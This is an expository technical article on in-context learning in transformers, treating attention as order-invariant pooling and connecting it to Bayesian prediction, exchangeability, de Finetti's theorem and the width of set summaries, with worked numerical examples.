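# In-context learning as symmetric pooling: how transformers combine the examples in a prompt

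## What does it mean for attention to pool the context?

In-context learning is the ability of a trained neural network to perform a new task from examples in its input, while its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay as they are. The networks in question are mostly transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, illustrate the ability with a very short prompt:

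> maison → house, chat → cat, chien →

A language model continues this prompt with "dog", although nothing in it mentions French, English or translation. An example is an input together with its label, such as *maison* with *house* (many papers call this a "demonstration"). The query input is the one without a label, here *chien*, and the model has to predict its label.

In-context learning became known in 2020 with GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion weights. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) typically gave the model 10 to 100 examples of a task and never updated its weights. On TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a task from the examples or recognises one from its training data.

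Either way, the transformer has to turn a handful of examples into a prediction, and one proposal is that it does this by pooling them. Attention, the mechanism that moves information between parts of the input, would take a sum or weighted average over the examples. An average doesn't depend on the order of the items, so if in-context learning works like this, putting *chat* before *maison* should make no difference to the translation of *chien*.

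### A test bed with a known right answer

Such a proposal is hard to test on natural language, because nobody knows the best possible prediction or how much of the task was in the training data. Most of the theory therefore uses a synthetic setting from Garg and colleagues. For each prompt, they draw a random function, show the transformer some inputs with their labels, and ask for the label of a new input. They define a model as in-context learning a class of functions if its average error over such prompts stays within a chosen threshold.

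The main case Garg and colleagues study is the linear function $f(x) = w^\top x$, where $w$ consists of 20 random numbers from a standard Gaussian distribution and the inputs $x_1, \dots, x_k$ come from the same distribution. The prompt gives each input $x_i$ followed by its label $y_i = w^\top x_i$, and ends with the query input $x_q$, for which the right answer is $w^\top x_q$. Every prompt has a fresh $w$, so the model cannot store the answer in its weights and must, in effect, work out $w$ from the examples. They trained a small GPT-2-style transformer (12 layers, 9.5 million weights) from scratch on 500,000 batches of 64 such prompts, with squared error as the loss.

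The natural comparison is with least squares, the textbook method for fitting a line, which is optimal here and recovers $w$ exactly once it has 20 examples. The transformer came close. Its squared error, divided by the dimension, was 0.02 with 20 examples and 0.0006 with 40. Memorisation does not explain this, because a predictor that picked the best match among the about 32 million different $w$ used in training would still have an error of around 0.2.

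Garg and colleagues also compared the transformer with the simplest form of pooling, which averages the products $y_i x_i$ to estimate $w$ and then takes the dot product of that estimate with the query input. This method did far worse than the transformer. The result doesn't count against pooling in general, because even least squares needs only two sums over the examples, $\sum_i x_i x_i^\top$ and $\sum_i y_i x_i$, and neither depends on the order of its terms. The open questions are which sums a transformer forms and what it does with them.

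### One attention layer

A transformer represents its input as a list of vectors called tokens. For convenience, we pack each example into one token, $z_i = (x_i, y_i)$, and write the query input as $z_q = (x_q, 0)$, with a zero where its label would go. Garg and colleagues gave inputs and labels separate tokens, which is closer to how text works. But the symmetry requires shuffling whole examples, because no model could match labels to inputs if they were all separate and unordered.

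The attention layer of Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, starts by multiplying tokens by three learned matrices. The query input's token yields a query vector $q = W_Q z_q$. Each example yields a key vector $k_i = W_K z_i$ and a value vector $v_i = W_V z_i$. (The query vector is a quantity inside the layer, and a different thing from the query input.) The layer then scores each example by how well its key matches the query vector,

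$$s_i = \frac{q^\top k_i}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. The division keeps the scores from growing so large that training stalls. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the layer's output is the weighted sum of the values:

$$u = \sum_i a_i v_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

The transformer adds $u$ to the query input's token, and this update is how information about the examples reaches the prediction.

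Now shuffle the examples, so that slot $i$ holds example $\pi(i)$ for some permutation $\pi$. The update becomes

$$u_\pi = \frac{\sum_i e^{s_{\pi(i)}}\, v_{\pi(i)}}{\sum_j e^{s_{\pi(j)}}}$$

$$\phantom{u_\pi} = \frac{\sum_i e^{s_i}\, v_i}{\sum_j e^{s_j}} = u.$$

The second line follows because $\pi$ visits every example exactly once, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. If the query input's token also attends to itself, it adds one term to both the numerator and the denominator, which the shuffle does not change. Real layers compute several such sums in parallel, in units called heads that each have their own matrices, and the argument applies to each head. The argument assumes that $s_i$ and $v_i$ depend on what example $i$ contains and not on the slot it occupies.

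### Invariance, equivariance and exchangeability

A function is permutation invariant if its output stays the same whatever the order of its inputs. For an in-context learner $f$, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Invariance in In-context Learning*, require

$$f(z_1, \dots, z_n, x_q) = f(z_{\pi(1)}, \dots, z_{\pi(n)}, x_q)$$

for every permutation $\pi$. The condition concerns only the prediction for the query input. It leaves open what the model outputs at the examples themselves.

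Those outputs matter once there is more than one layer, because the examples then attend to one another and their tokens change before the query input's token pools them. Attention among the examples is permutation equivariant, which means that reordering the inputs reorders the outputs in the same way and changes nothing else, or $f(\pi x) = \pi f(x)$. This follows from applying the algebra above to each example in turn. Layers that process each token separately are also equivariant. *Set Transformer* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) builds a transformer for unordered data by stacking equivariant layers and putting an invariant pooling step on top, and shows that the whole network is then invariant. Adding layers therefore does not by itself make the output depend on the order of the examples.

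Exchangeability is a property of data, where invariance and equivariance are properties of functions. Random variables are exchangeable if their joint probability is the same in every order:

$$P(Y_1, \dots, Y_n) = P(Y_{\pi(1)}, \dots, Y_{\pi(n)}).$$

Order then "has no statistical relevance", as *Probabilistic symmetries and invariant neural networks* (2019) puts it. Exchangeable data need not be independent. Take a coin that has either two heads or two tails, with even odds. The first toss determines all the others, so the tosses are dependent, but heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads are equally probable because both are impossible. The examples in Garg and colleagues' prompts are also dependent but exchangeable. They share a hidden $w$, so each one is informative about the rest, but every order is equally likely, which is roughly why the best prediction does not depend on the order.

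A predictor can be invariant to the order of its context and still generate sequences that are not exchangeable. Mittal, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling*, argue that earlier work on transformers confused invariance with exchangeability. Suppose a predictor gives heads a probability of 0.5 on the first toss and 0.9 on every later toss, whatever came before. Its predictions ignore the order of past tosses. But in the sequences it generates, heads-then-tails has probability $0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05$ and tails-then-heads has probability $0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$, whereas exchangeability requires the two to be equal. In-context learning usually involves a single prediction from a given context, and for that purpose invariance is the property that matters.

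### Three ways to pool

Pooling combines a set of vectors into a sum or weighted average that does not depend on their order. In *An Analysis of Attention via the Lens of Exchangeability*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022) describe attention in general as computing scores by some rule, normalising them, and using them as weights in a sum of values. Softmax attention is one choice of scoring rule and normalisation, and theorists often use two simpler ones.

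| Form | Weight on example $i$ | Pooled vector |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform attention | $\frac{1}{n}$ | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i v_i$ |
| Linear attention | $\frac{1}{n}\, q^\top k_i$ | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (q^\top k_i)\, v_i$ |
| Softmax attention | $\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$ | $\frac{\sum_i e^{s_i} v_i}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$ |

Uniform attention ignores the scores and takes a plain mean. It sounds too crude to be useful, but the mean can be of anything a network computes from an example. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, study predictors of the form

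$$\rho\big(\bar\phi,\, x_q\big), \qquad \bar\phi = \frac{\phi(z_1) + \dots + \phi(z_n)}{n},$$

where one network, $\phi$, encodes each example separately and another, $\rho$, combines the mean with the query input. All the interesting work happens before and after the pooling.

Linear attention keeps the dot products and drops the softmax. (Some papers also leave out the factor $1/n$, which makes no difference to the symmetry.) Its weights can be negative, and they need not sum to one. Its great convenience is that the query vector comes out of the sum:

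$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (q^\top k_i)\, v_i = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i v_i k_i^\top\right) q.$$

The single matrix in brackets contains everything the examples contribute, and its size does not grow with the number of examples. *Context Collapse* (2026) uses this linear form first because it is tractable, and also because one linear head matches or outperforms two softmax heads on linear regression. The form remains a standard model. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), for example, starts from softmax attention and replaces it with the linear form.

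Softmax attention is the standard form in language models, and the query vector does not come out of its sum. The layer has to pool afresh for each query input. One may reasonably wonder, then, whether theorems about linear attention carry over. Boursier and Boyer (2025), in *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime*, supply a partial answer. They leave aside position codes (information about each token's place in the sequence) and masks (rules about which tokens may attend to which), and treat the context as a cloud of points with no order. If the points come independently from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, then as their number grows the softmax output approaches

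$$V\, \Gamma\, K^\top Q\, z,$$

where $z$ is the query token, $\Gamma$ is the covariance of the points, and $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the learned matrices. This is exactly what linear attention gives on average over the same distribution. For prompts of finite length they bound the gap between the softmax output and its limit, and the bound shrinks more slowly the more widely the points spread. So linear attention is a fair stand-in for softmax attention on long Gaussian prompts. The limit is much less informative about a prompt with five sentences in it, and Boursier and Boyer themselves note that softmax attention does markedly better in practice.

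### A case by hand

Take the function $y = 2x$, three examples $(1, 2)$, $(2, 4)$ and $(-1, -2)$, and the query input $x_q = 1$, for which the right answer is 2. Let each example's key be its input and its value be its label, and let the query vector be $x_q$. The scores are then 1, 2 and −1.

Uniform attention averages the labels:

$$\frac{2 + 4 - 2}{3} \approx 1.33.$$

Linear attention multiplies each label by its score first:

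$$\frac{1 \cdot 2 + 2 \cdot 4 + (-1)(-2)}{3} = \frac{12}{3} = 4.$$

Softmax attention uses the exponentials of the scores, which are about 2.72, 7.39 and 0.37:

$$\frac{2.72 \cdot 2 + 7.39 \cdot 4 - 0.37 \cdot 2}{2.72 + 7.39 + 0.37} \approx 3.27.$$

If we move the last example to the front, the order becomes $(-1, -2)$, $(1, 2)$, $(2, 4)$. The three numerators are now $-2 + 2 + 4$, $2 + 2 + 8$ and $-0.74 + 5.44 + 29.56$, and the results are still 1.33, 4 and 3.27.

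By contrast, a rule that keeps a running value and moves it halfway towards each new label depends on the order of the labels. Starting from zero, the value ends at 0.25 in the original order and at 2.25 in the new one. Recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, depend on order in this way by design. Mittal, Bracher and colleagues (2025) make this point about one such network, the GRU, in *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation*, where they compare it with transformers and plain pooling networks.

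None of the three pooled outputs equals 2, so symmetry does not guarantee accuracy. Linear attention overshoots because it amounts to Garg and colleagues' simple baseline, the average of $y_i x_i$. That average estimates the slope correctly only when the squared inputs average one, and here they average two. We can fix this by encoding each example as the pair $(x_i y_i,\, x_i^2)$ and taking a plain mean, which gives $(4, 2)$. Dividing the first number by the second and multiplying by $x_q$ gives exactly 2. This is least squares, computed using uniform attention with a little arithmetic before and after it, and the result is still the same for every order of the examples.

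### What the pooling account claims

According to the pooling account, the context acts as a set, so only which examples are present matters, and the prediction depends on them only through a pooled summary like the ones above. Both claims follow from simple algebra for the single attention layer written out earlier, but for trained models they are empirical and could be false.

Chaudhry and Gadkari (2026), in *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers*, offer some small-scale evidence. They trained a two-layer transformer to predict which of two overlapping Gaussian clouds a new point came from, given labelled points in the prompt. The positions of the clouds changed from prompt to prompt. The model was right 78.3% of the time, against 84.6% for an ideal classifier that knows where the clouds are. Without position codes it scored 78.2%, and Chaudhry and Gadkari conclude that the model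 treats its context as a set. The comparison supports only the weaker claim that the task does not require position codes. Showing that a model with position codes ignores order would require shuffling its examples and comparing the predictions.

In the same experiments, Chaudhry and Gadkari froze the query and key matrices so that training could not shape the attention scores, and accuracy fell to 49.6%, which is chance. The weighting therefore had to be learnable, at least in this model, but the result does not rule out a plain mean, because freezing the matrices does not make the scores equal. The model's outputs also correlated only weakly with an average of the labels weighted by similarity to the query input, so the summary it forms of the context is evidently richer than that average.

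The pooling account can fail because of the data or the architecture. Wakayama and Suzuki note that if the examples in a prompt depend on one another, the best prediction may depend on their order. Fang and colleagues trace the order sensitivity of language models to position codes and the causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The GPT-2-type transformer that Garg and colleagues trained has both.

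## Why would the best predictor ignore the order of its examples?

Training pushes a transformer towards predictions with low error. So if the predictor with the lowest possible error ignores the order of its examples, training should push even a model with position codes and a causal mask towards treating its context as a set. For one common kind of data, the best predictor provably does ignore order.

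### The argument from Bayes' rule

Suppose that every prompt has a hidden task $f$, such as the linear function behind one of Garg and colleagues' prompts. The prior $p(f)$ is the probability of each task before any examples arrive. Given the task, the examples $z_1, \dots, z_n$ are independent draws. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, which is the probability of each task in the light of the examples:

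$$p(f \mid z_1, \dots, z_n) = \frac{p(f)\prod_i p(z_i \mid f)}{p(z_1, \dots, z_n)}.$$

The numerator contains one factor per example, and the order of the factors does not change their product. The denominator sums the numerator over all tasks, so it does not depend on the order either.

The best prediction follows from the posterior. If a model answers $m$ for the query input $x_q$, its expected squared error, given the examples, is

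$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x_q) - m)^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}\big(f(x_q)\big) + \big(\mathbb{E}[f(x_q)] - m\big)^2,$$

where the means and the variance are over the posterior. The model controls only the last term, which vanishes when $m$ is the posterior mean. That answer is the Bayes predictor, the prediction with the lowest expected error given the examples and the distribution of tasks. Since the posterior is the same for every order of the examples, so is its mean, and the Bayes predictor is permutation invariant.

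### Two counts are enough for a coin

Take a coin that lands heads with unknown probability $\theta$, and suppose that every value of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely in advance. Four tosses come up heads, heads, heads, tails. Each head contributes a factor $\theta$ to the product and each tail a factor $1 - \theta$, so the posterior is proportional to $\theta^3(1-\theta)$. The probability of heads on the next toss is the posterior mean of $\theta$:

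$$\frac{\int_0^1 \theta \cdot \theta^3(1-\theta)\, d\theta}{\int_0^1 \theta^3(1-\theta)\, d\theta} = \frac{1/30}{1/20} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

If the tail comes first, the product and the answer are the same, but the predictions along the way differ. With the tail last, the probability of heads goes from 1/2 to 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5 before falling back to 2/3. With the tail first, it goes from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/2 and 3/5 before reaching 2/3.

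In general, $h$ heads in $n$ tosses give a prediction of $(h+1)/(n+2)$. The two counts $h$ and $n$ are a sufficient statistic, meaning that once you know them, the full sequence of tosses adds no information about the coin. Pooling can compute both counts because they are sums over the tosses. A mean alone is not enough, because three heads in four tosses and six in eight have the same mean, 0.75, but the Bayes predictions are 2/3 and 7/10. Uniform attention computes a mean, so it would have to get the number of tosses from somewhere else.

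Linear regression works in the same way. If the weights $w$ have a standard Gaussian prior and the labels have Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the posterior mean of $w$ is

$$\hat{w} = \Big(\sum_i x_i x_i^\top + \sigma^2 I\Big)^{-1} \sum_i y_i x_i,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. This is ridge regression, a version of least squares that pulls the weights towards zero, and it needs only the two sums that least squares needs.

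### De Finetti's converse

So far the argument has started from a hidden task and concluded that order is irrelevant. De Finetti's theorem goes the other way. If an infinite sequence is exchangeable, then under mild conditions there is some hidden variable $\theta$, given which the terms are independent draws from a single distribution. In a formula, for every $n$,

$$P(z_1, \dots, z_n) = \int \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(z_i \mid \theta)\, \pi(\theta)\, d\theta,$$

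where $\pi$ is a prior over $\theta$. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, apply this to in-context learning. A model that generates exchangeable examples makes the same predictions as Bayesian inference about some hidden $\theta$, even if nobody gave it a prior. (Their tests found that real language models violate a consequence of exchangeability.)

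The theorem requires a sequence that is infinite or can be extended without end. If you draw both balls from a bag holding one red and one blue, red-blue and blue-red are equally likely, so the two draws are exchangeable. But independent draws from a single distribution always leave some chance of red-red or blue-blue, as does any mixture of such draws, and this bag allows neither. The best prediction still ignores order, because the probability of the next item is the probability of the sequence including that item divided by the probability of the items already seen. Exchangeability makes both probabilities the same for every order of the items already seen.

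### Averaging over orders cannot raise the expected error

Averaging a predictor's answers over every order of the examples removes any dependence on order. Wakayama and Suzuki prove that this never increases the expected squared error when the examples are independent given the task.

The proof uses the convexity of the squared loss. Let $M_\pi$ be the prediction for order $\pi$, let $\bar{M}$ be the average over all $n!$ orders, and let $y$ be the right answer. Then

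$$\frac{1}{n!}\sum_\pi (y - M_\pi)^2 = (y - \bar{M})^2 + \frac{1}{n!}\sum_\pi (M_\pi - \bar{M})^2.$$

The last term measures how much the predictions vary between orders. It cannot be negative, so the error of the averaged prediction is at most the average error across orders. Because every order of exchangeable examples is equally likely, the average on the left has the same expected value as the original predictor's error on the examples in the order they arrive. The averaged predictor is therefore at least as good in expectation, and strictly better if the original predictor is sensitive to order.

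The rule in the previous section starts at zero and moves halfway towards each new label. For the labels 2, 4 and −2, where the right answer was 2, the six possible orders give predictions of 0.25, 2.25, 1.75, 0, 1 and 1.75. Their mean squared error is about 1.38. The average of the six predictions is 1.17, which has a squared error of 0.69, so averaging roughly halves the error in this case. Three of the orders have a squared error of only 0.06, but nothing in the examples shows which orders those are.

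The inequality compares a predictor only with its own average, so an invariant predictor can still do worse than a different, order-sensitive one. Mittal and colleagues found an example when they compared networks that estimate posteriors. On linear regression with 100 input dimensions, a plain pooling network had a loss of 76.4 under one of their training methods, while the order-dependent GRU had a lower loss of 61.3. A transformer without order information reached 29.4.

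### Training towards the Bayes predictor

The Bayes predictor is best, but it is hard to compute because the integral over tasks has no closed form for most priors. In *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) avoid the integral by training a network on simulated data, and they call the result a prior-data fitted network. Each training step draws a task from the prior, generates a dataset from it, hides some of the labels, and adjusts the network to give the hidden labels higher probability.

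In the coin example, suppose we simulate many coins, each with its own $\theta$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, toss each one five times and hide the last toss. Among the coins with three heads in the first four tosses, about two thirds of the hidden tosses will be heads. For these coins, a network that has to predict the hidden toss does best by answering 2/3, and it doesn't need to be given $\theta$ or a posterior.

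The general argument is about the loss. Müller and colleagues minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(y \mid x, D)\big],$$

where $D$ is the set of examples, $x$ is the query input, $y$ is its hidden label and $q$ is the probability from the network. They show that this equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the exact Bayesian prediction and $q$, plus a constant that the network cannot change. (The divergence is a measure of the difference between two distributions, and is zero only if they are the same.) The minimum is thus the exact Bayesian prediction, provided that the network can represent it. This prediction is a whole distribution over labels, and its mean is the answer that minimises squared error.

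They tested the method on Gaussian processes, which are priors over functions and have a formula for the exact Bayesian prediction. The network's means and confidence intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. On datasets of up to 2,000 examples, the loss came very close to the optimum, and training on more datasets brought it closer. When the settings of the Gaussian process were unknown, and so no exact formula existed, the network beat two standard approximations and ran more than 200 times faster than either. The same method later produced models for tabular data.

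Müller and colleagues designed these networks without position codes so that they would be invariant to the order of the examples. Their success shows that an invariant transformer can come close to the Bayes predictor, but not that training would bring an order-sensitive architecture close to it too.

### How close does training get?

Real training uses a finite number of prompts, and Wakayama and Suzuki work out how this affects prediction error. Each prompt comes from one of $T$ types of task, such as linear functions or some family of nonlinear ones. A type is drawn first, then a function of that type, then up to $p$ independent inputs with noisy labels. The model is the uniform-attention predictor from the previous section. It encodes each example as $m$ non-negative numbers that sum to one, so the mean of these codes is a kind of soft histogram showing how much of the context falls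 into each of $m$ overlapping bins.

Their starting point is the identity for squared error given above, averaged over prompts and over context lengths from 1 to $p$:

$$\text{expected error} = \text{Bayes gap} + \text{posterior variance}.$$

The Bayes gap is the mean squared distance between the model's prediction and the Bayes predictor's. The posterior variance is the uncertainty about the task that remains after seeing the examples, and it is the same for every model. Suppose a model estimates the bias of our coin by the fraction of heads, 0.75, where the Bayes predictor gives 2/3. The squared difference is about 0.007, while the posterior variance of $\theta$ is about 0.032. Most of this model's expected error is therefore posterior variance, which only more tosses could reduce.

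For the Bayes gap, Wakayama and Suzuki prove an upper bound that depends on the number of pretraining prompts, $N$, and their length, $p$. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, it is

$$m^{-2\alpha/d} + \frac{m}{pN} + \frac{1}{N}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of input dimensions plus one for the label, and $\alpha$, which is at most 1, describes how smoothly the Bayes predictor responds to small changes in the examples. The first term is the error from using a histogram with $m$ bins. It shrinks as the bins get finer, but slowly when $d$ is large. The second term is the error from learning $m$ features from $pN$ examples in total, so finer bins need more data. The third term depends only on the number of prompts, because each prompt contains a single task, however long it is.

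The best choice of $m$ balances the first two terms, which leaves $(pN)^{-2\alpha/(d+2\alpha)} + 1/N$. With five input dimensions and $\alpha = 1$, the first part is $(pN)^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many examples. This is slow, but the symmetry keeps $d$ at six however long the prompt is. A network that took the context as an ordered list would do far worse, because the dimension of its problem would grow with the number of examples.

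A second theorem concerns the mixture of task types. One might expect a model trained on many types to pay for its breadth on each of them. Wakayama and Suzuki show that the price disappears quickly. After $k$ examples, the posterior variance is at most

$$R_k + 5B^2\left(\frac{1-a}{a}\, e^{-Dk/2} + (T-1)\, e^{-Ck}\right).$$

$R_k$ is the minimax risk of the true type, the lowest worst-case error that any predictor could guarantee if it knew the type. The rest is the extra error from not knowing the type, and it falls exponentially with $k$. $B$ is a limit on the size of the function values, $a$ is the share of prompts that belong to the true type, and $D$ and $C$ are positive constants that describe how fast the examples tell the types apart. The theorem assumes that each new example is, on average, evidence against every wrong type, so it would not help with two types that make nearly the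 same predictions.

The third result covers inputs that differ from those in pretraining, while the tasks and the noise stay the same. The Bayes gap can change by at most a constant times the Wasserstein distance between the old and new distributions of prompts. This distance is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The constant is larger for models that are more sensitive to small changes in their input. Because the result is an upper bound, a given shift may do much less harm. The shift adds no such term to the posterior variance, which depends only on the prompts at test time.

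Only the identity and the mixture result apply to any architecture. The bound in $N$ and $p$ holds for uniform attention. Wakayama and Suzuki explain that softmax attention is harder to analyse because its weights depend on the whole prompt.

### What trained transformers do

To see whether the same pattern appears in a more realistic model, Wakayama and Suzuki trained 12-layer GPT-2-style transformers with softmax attention and no position codes. They used two types of task with five-dimensional inputs, for which they could compute the Bayes predictor exactly. The Bayes gap generally fell as they increased the number of prompts or the prompt length. A formula with the terms $pN$ and $N$ accounted for 91% of the variation in the gap, compared with 3% for a formula in $N$ alone and 2% for one in $p$ alone. The joint formula has one more free parameter, but that can hardly explain so large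 a difference. Wakayama and Suzuki read the fit as support for the bound's general form, not its exact exponents.

They also tried a harder mixture of three types. These are the mean squared errors at the lowest noise level:

| Examples in context | Transformer | Bayes predictor | Bayes predictor that knows the type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.15 | 18.03 | 4.06 |
| 3 | 1.81 | 1.74 | 1.14 |
| 5 | 0.156 | 0.109 | 0.013 |

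The transformer stays fairly close to the Bayes predictor throughout. Not knowing the type adds a lot of error after one example and much less after five, as the theorem predicts. But even after five examples, when the Bayes predictor gives the wrong types a combined probability of only 0.1%, its error is eight times that of the predictor that knows the type.

Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2024), in *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism*, compared a similar transformer with the Bayes predictor more closely. They trained it on linear functions of ten inputs, in which the first weight was 3 for half of the prompts and −3 for the rest, and the other nine weights were random. Its errors matched the Bayes predictor's almost exactly at every context length. Two predictors can have matching errors and still make different predictions, so they also solved for the weights $w$ implied by the transformer's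 predictions on 20 test inputs. These weights were almost identical to the Bayes predictor's.

The Bayes predictor for such a mixture is a weighted average of the best predictions for each type, and the weights shift towards the true type as the number of examples grows. Panwar and colleagues conclude that a model need not first recognise the task and then solve it, because the same calculation does both. This bears on the question that Brown and colleagues left open about GPT-3, although Panwar and colleagues studied much simpler tasks.

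Panwar and colleagues also report that on ordinary linear regression the transformer performed equally well however they permuted the examples. Average performance is a weak test of invariance, because if the examples are exchangeable, any predictor has the same expected error in every order, even if its individual answers change a lot with the order. The match with the Bayesian weights is better evidence, since a model that is always close to an invariant predictor can't change its answer much when the examples are shuffled. Their transformers had a causal mask, which in principle breaks the symmetry, so training must have brought the models close to invariance.

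More recently, *Universal priors* (2026) found a similar result for a problem in which the hidden quantity is itself a probability distribution. It used priors with 2, 5 or 10 candidate distributions so that the exact Bayes estimator was easy to compute. It reports that the squared distance between the transformer and this estimator was small compared with the estimator's regret, which is its excess error from not knowing the true distribution.

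A transformer can depart from the Bayes predictor for its training data. Panwar and colleagues also trained models on noisy linear regression with a fixed pool of weight vectors, varying the size of the pool from 2 to about a million. With up to 64 vectors, the final model behaved like the Bayes predictor for that pool. With 4,096 or more, it behaved like ridge regression, which is the Bayes predictor when weight vectors can be any Gaussian draw, not just those in the pool. With pool sizes in between, it matched neither. These models first learned to handle new weight vectors about as well as ridge regression does, then partly lost the ability as training went on. But both predictors are permutation invariant, and these departures are not evidence that the model had begun to use the order of its examples.

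### When order carries information

This argument assumes that the examples are independent given the task. Wakayama and Suzuki note that this is false if the data drift over the course of a prompt. It is also false for a Markov chain, in which the probability of each item depends on the item before it, so reordering the examples can greatly change the best prediction.

The sequences ABABABAB and AAAABBBB each contain four As and four Bs, start with A and end with B. Suppose that a Markov chain with unknown transition probabilities produced each one, and that every value of these probabilities is equally likely in advance. Since both sequences end in B, the prediction for the next letter depends on what has followed B so far. In the first sequence, A has followed B three times out of three, so the coin formula gives a probability of $(3+1)/(3+2) = 4/5$ that the next letter is A. In the second,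 A has never followed B in three chances, and the probability is $1/5$. A predictor that saw only an unordered set of letters would have to give the same answer for both, because it couldn't tell which letters had followed B.

Markov chains still have a weaker symmetry, because the probability of a sequence depends only on its first letter and on how many times each pair of adjacent letters occurs. For example, ABAAB and AABAB both start with A and contain AB twice and AA and BA once each, so they are equally probable under every Markov chain. Diaconis and Freedman (1980), in *De Finetti's Theorem for Markov Chains*, call a process partially exchangeable if any two sequences with the same starting state and the same transition counts have equal probability. Zaman (1984), in *Urn Models for Markov Exchangeability*, credits the idea to de Finetti.

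Diaconis and Freedman prove a version of de Finetti's theorem for Markov chains. A recurrent process, which keeps returning to its starting state, is partially exchangeable if and only if it is a mixture of Markov chains. The hidden variable is a table of transition probabilities, and the starting state and the transition counts together form the sufficient statistic.

A model can still pool here, but it has to pool adjacent pairs of letters instead of single letters. It needs the letters' order to join each letter to the one before it, but the transition counts are sums over these pairs, so it can then pool the pairs as an unordered set.

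## How much can a pooled summary hold?

Two counts are enough to summarize a series of coin flips, and two sums over the examples are enough for linear regression. These problems are easy to summarize, and it isn't obvious that a sum could replace the examples in general, or how many numbers it would have to contain.

### Any invariant function as a function of a sum

Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, studied functions of the form

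$$f(X) = \rho\Big(\sum_{x \in X} \phi(x)\Big),$$

where $\phi$ turns each element of the set $X$ into a list of features and $\rho$ turns the sum of these lists into an answer. The number of entries in the sum is the width of the summary. Every function of this form is permutation invariant. Zaheer and colleagues proved that the converse also holds when the elements come from a countable collection, such as the words of a language: every invariant function has this form.

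In that case, a single number is enough. Number the possible elements 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let $\phi$ map element $c$ to $4^{-c}$. The set containing elements 1 and 3 then has the sum $4^{-1} + 4^{-3}$, which is 0.101 in base 4. The digits show which elements are present, so $\rho$ can map the sum to the answer for that set.

Real numbers are not countable, and the proof for them uses powers. For sets of exactly $M$ numbers between 0 and 1, Zaheer and colleagues take $\phi(x) = (1, x, x^2, \dots, x^M)$, which gives a summary of width $M+1$. For example, if two numbers sum to 0.5 and their squares sum to 0.13, their product must be $(0.5^2 - 0.13)/2 = 0.06$, so the numbers are 0.2 and 0.3. Larger sets work the same way, with more powers. Because the summary determines the whole set, $\rho$ can compute any function of the set from it. Zaheer and colleagues could prove this only for sets of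 a fixed size, but conjectured that the form was fully general.

Least squares fits the form with a much narrower summary. The features of an example are

$$\phi(x, y) = (x x^\top,\; y x),$$

and $\rho$ solves for the weights and applies them to the query input. Take three examples with two inputs each: $(1,0)$ with label 3, $(0,1)$ with label 1, and $(1,1)$ with label 4. The sums are

$$\sum_i x_i x_i^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \sum_i y_i x_i = \begin{pmatrix} 7 \\ 5 \end{pmatrix},$$

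and the weights $w = (3, 1)$ solve the resulting equations. In Garg and colleagues' setting, with 20 inputs, the first sum has 210 distinct entries and the second has 20. These 230 numbers are enough for 40 examples or for 40 million.

Linear attention leaves out the first sum, which records the correlations between inputs. In *Test-time regression*, Wang, Shi and Fox (2025) trace a weakness of linear attention to this omission. In the example above, dividing $(7, 5)$ by the number of examples gives weights of about $(2.33, 1.67)$ instead of $(3, 1)$.

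### How wide must the summary be?

The base-4 code packs a whole set into one number, but a neural network could not use it. Neural networks compute continuous functions, and $\phi$ jumps between neighbouring fractions because their positions in the numbering can be far apart. Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues (2019), in *On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets*, therefore required both $\phi$ and $\rho$ to be continuous. They proved that a summary of width $M$ is then enough for every continuous invariant function of up to $M$ real numbers, and that no smaller width is enough for all of them.

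Their proof that the width cannot be smaller uses the maximum. Suppose that a summary lets $\rho$ compute the maximum of any set of up to $M$ numbers, and that two sets of the same size have the same summary. They must have the same maximum. If we remove it from both sets, we subtract the same features from both sums, so the remaining sets still have equal summaries and therefore equal maxima. Repeating this shows that the two sets are identical. Different sets of $M$ numbers must therefore have different summaries, which is impossible for a continuous map if the summary has fewer than $M$ entries.

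So a summary that can support every continuous function does not compress the data. The same is true when the elements are vectors, as examples are. *Universal Representation of Permutation-Invariant Functions on Vectors and Tensors* (2023) cites a construction of width $2N(D+1)+1$ for $N$ elements of $D$ numbers each. For 40 examples, each with 20 inputs and a label, that is 1,761 numbers, about twice as many as the examples contain.

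Many functions need far less. The mean requires only a sum and a count, and least squares has a fixed width. The limit also concerns exact answers, and a good approximation can be much cheaper. The quantity

$$\frac{1}{\beta} \log \sum_i e^{\beta x_i}$$

uses a summary with one entry, and it exceeds the maximum of $M$ numbers by at most $(\log M)/\beta$. For the numbers 1, 2 and 3 and $\beta = 10$, it gives 3.000005.

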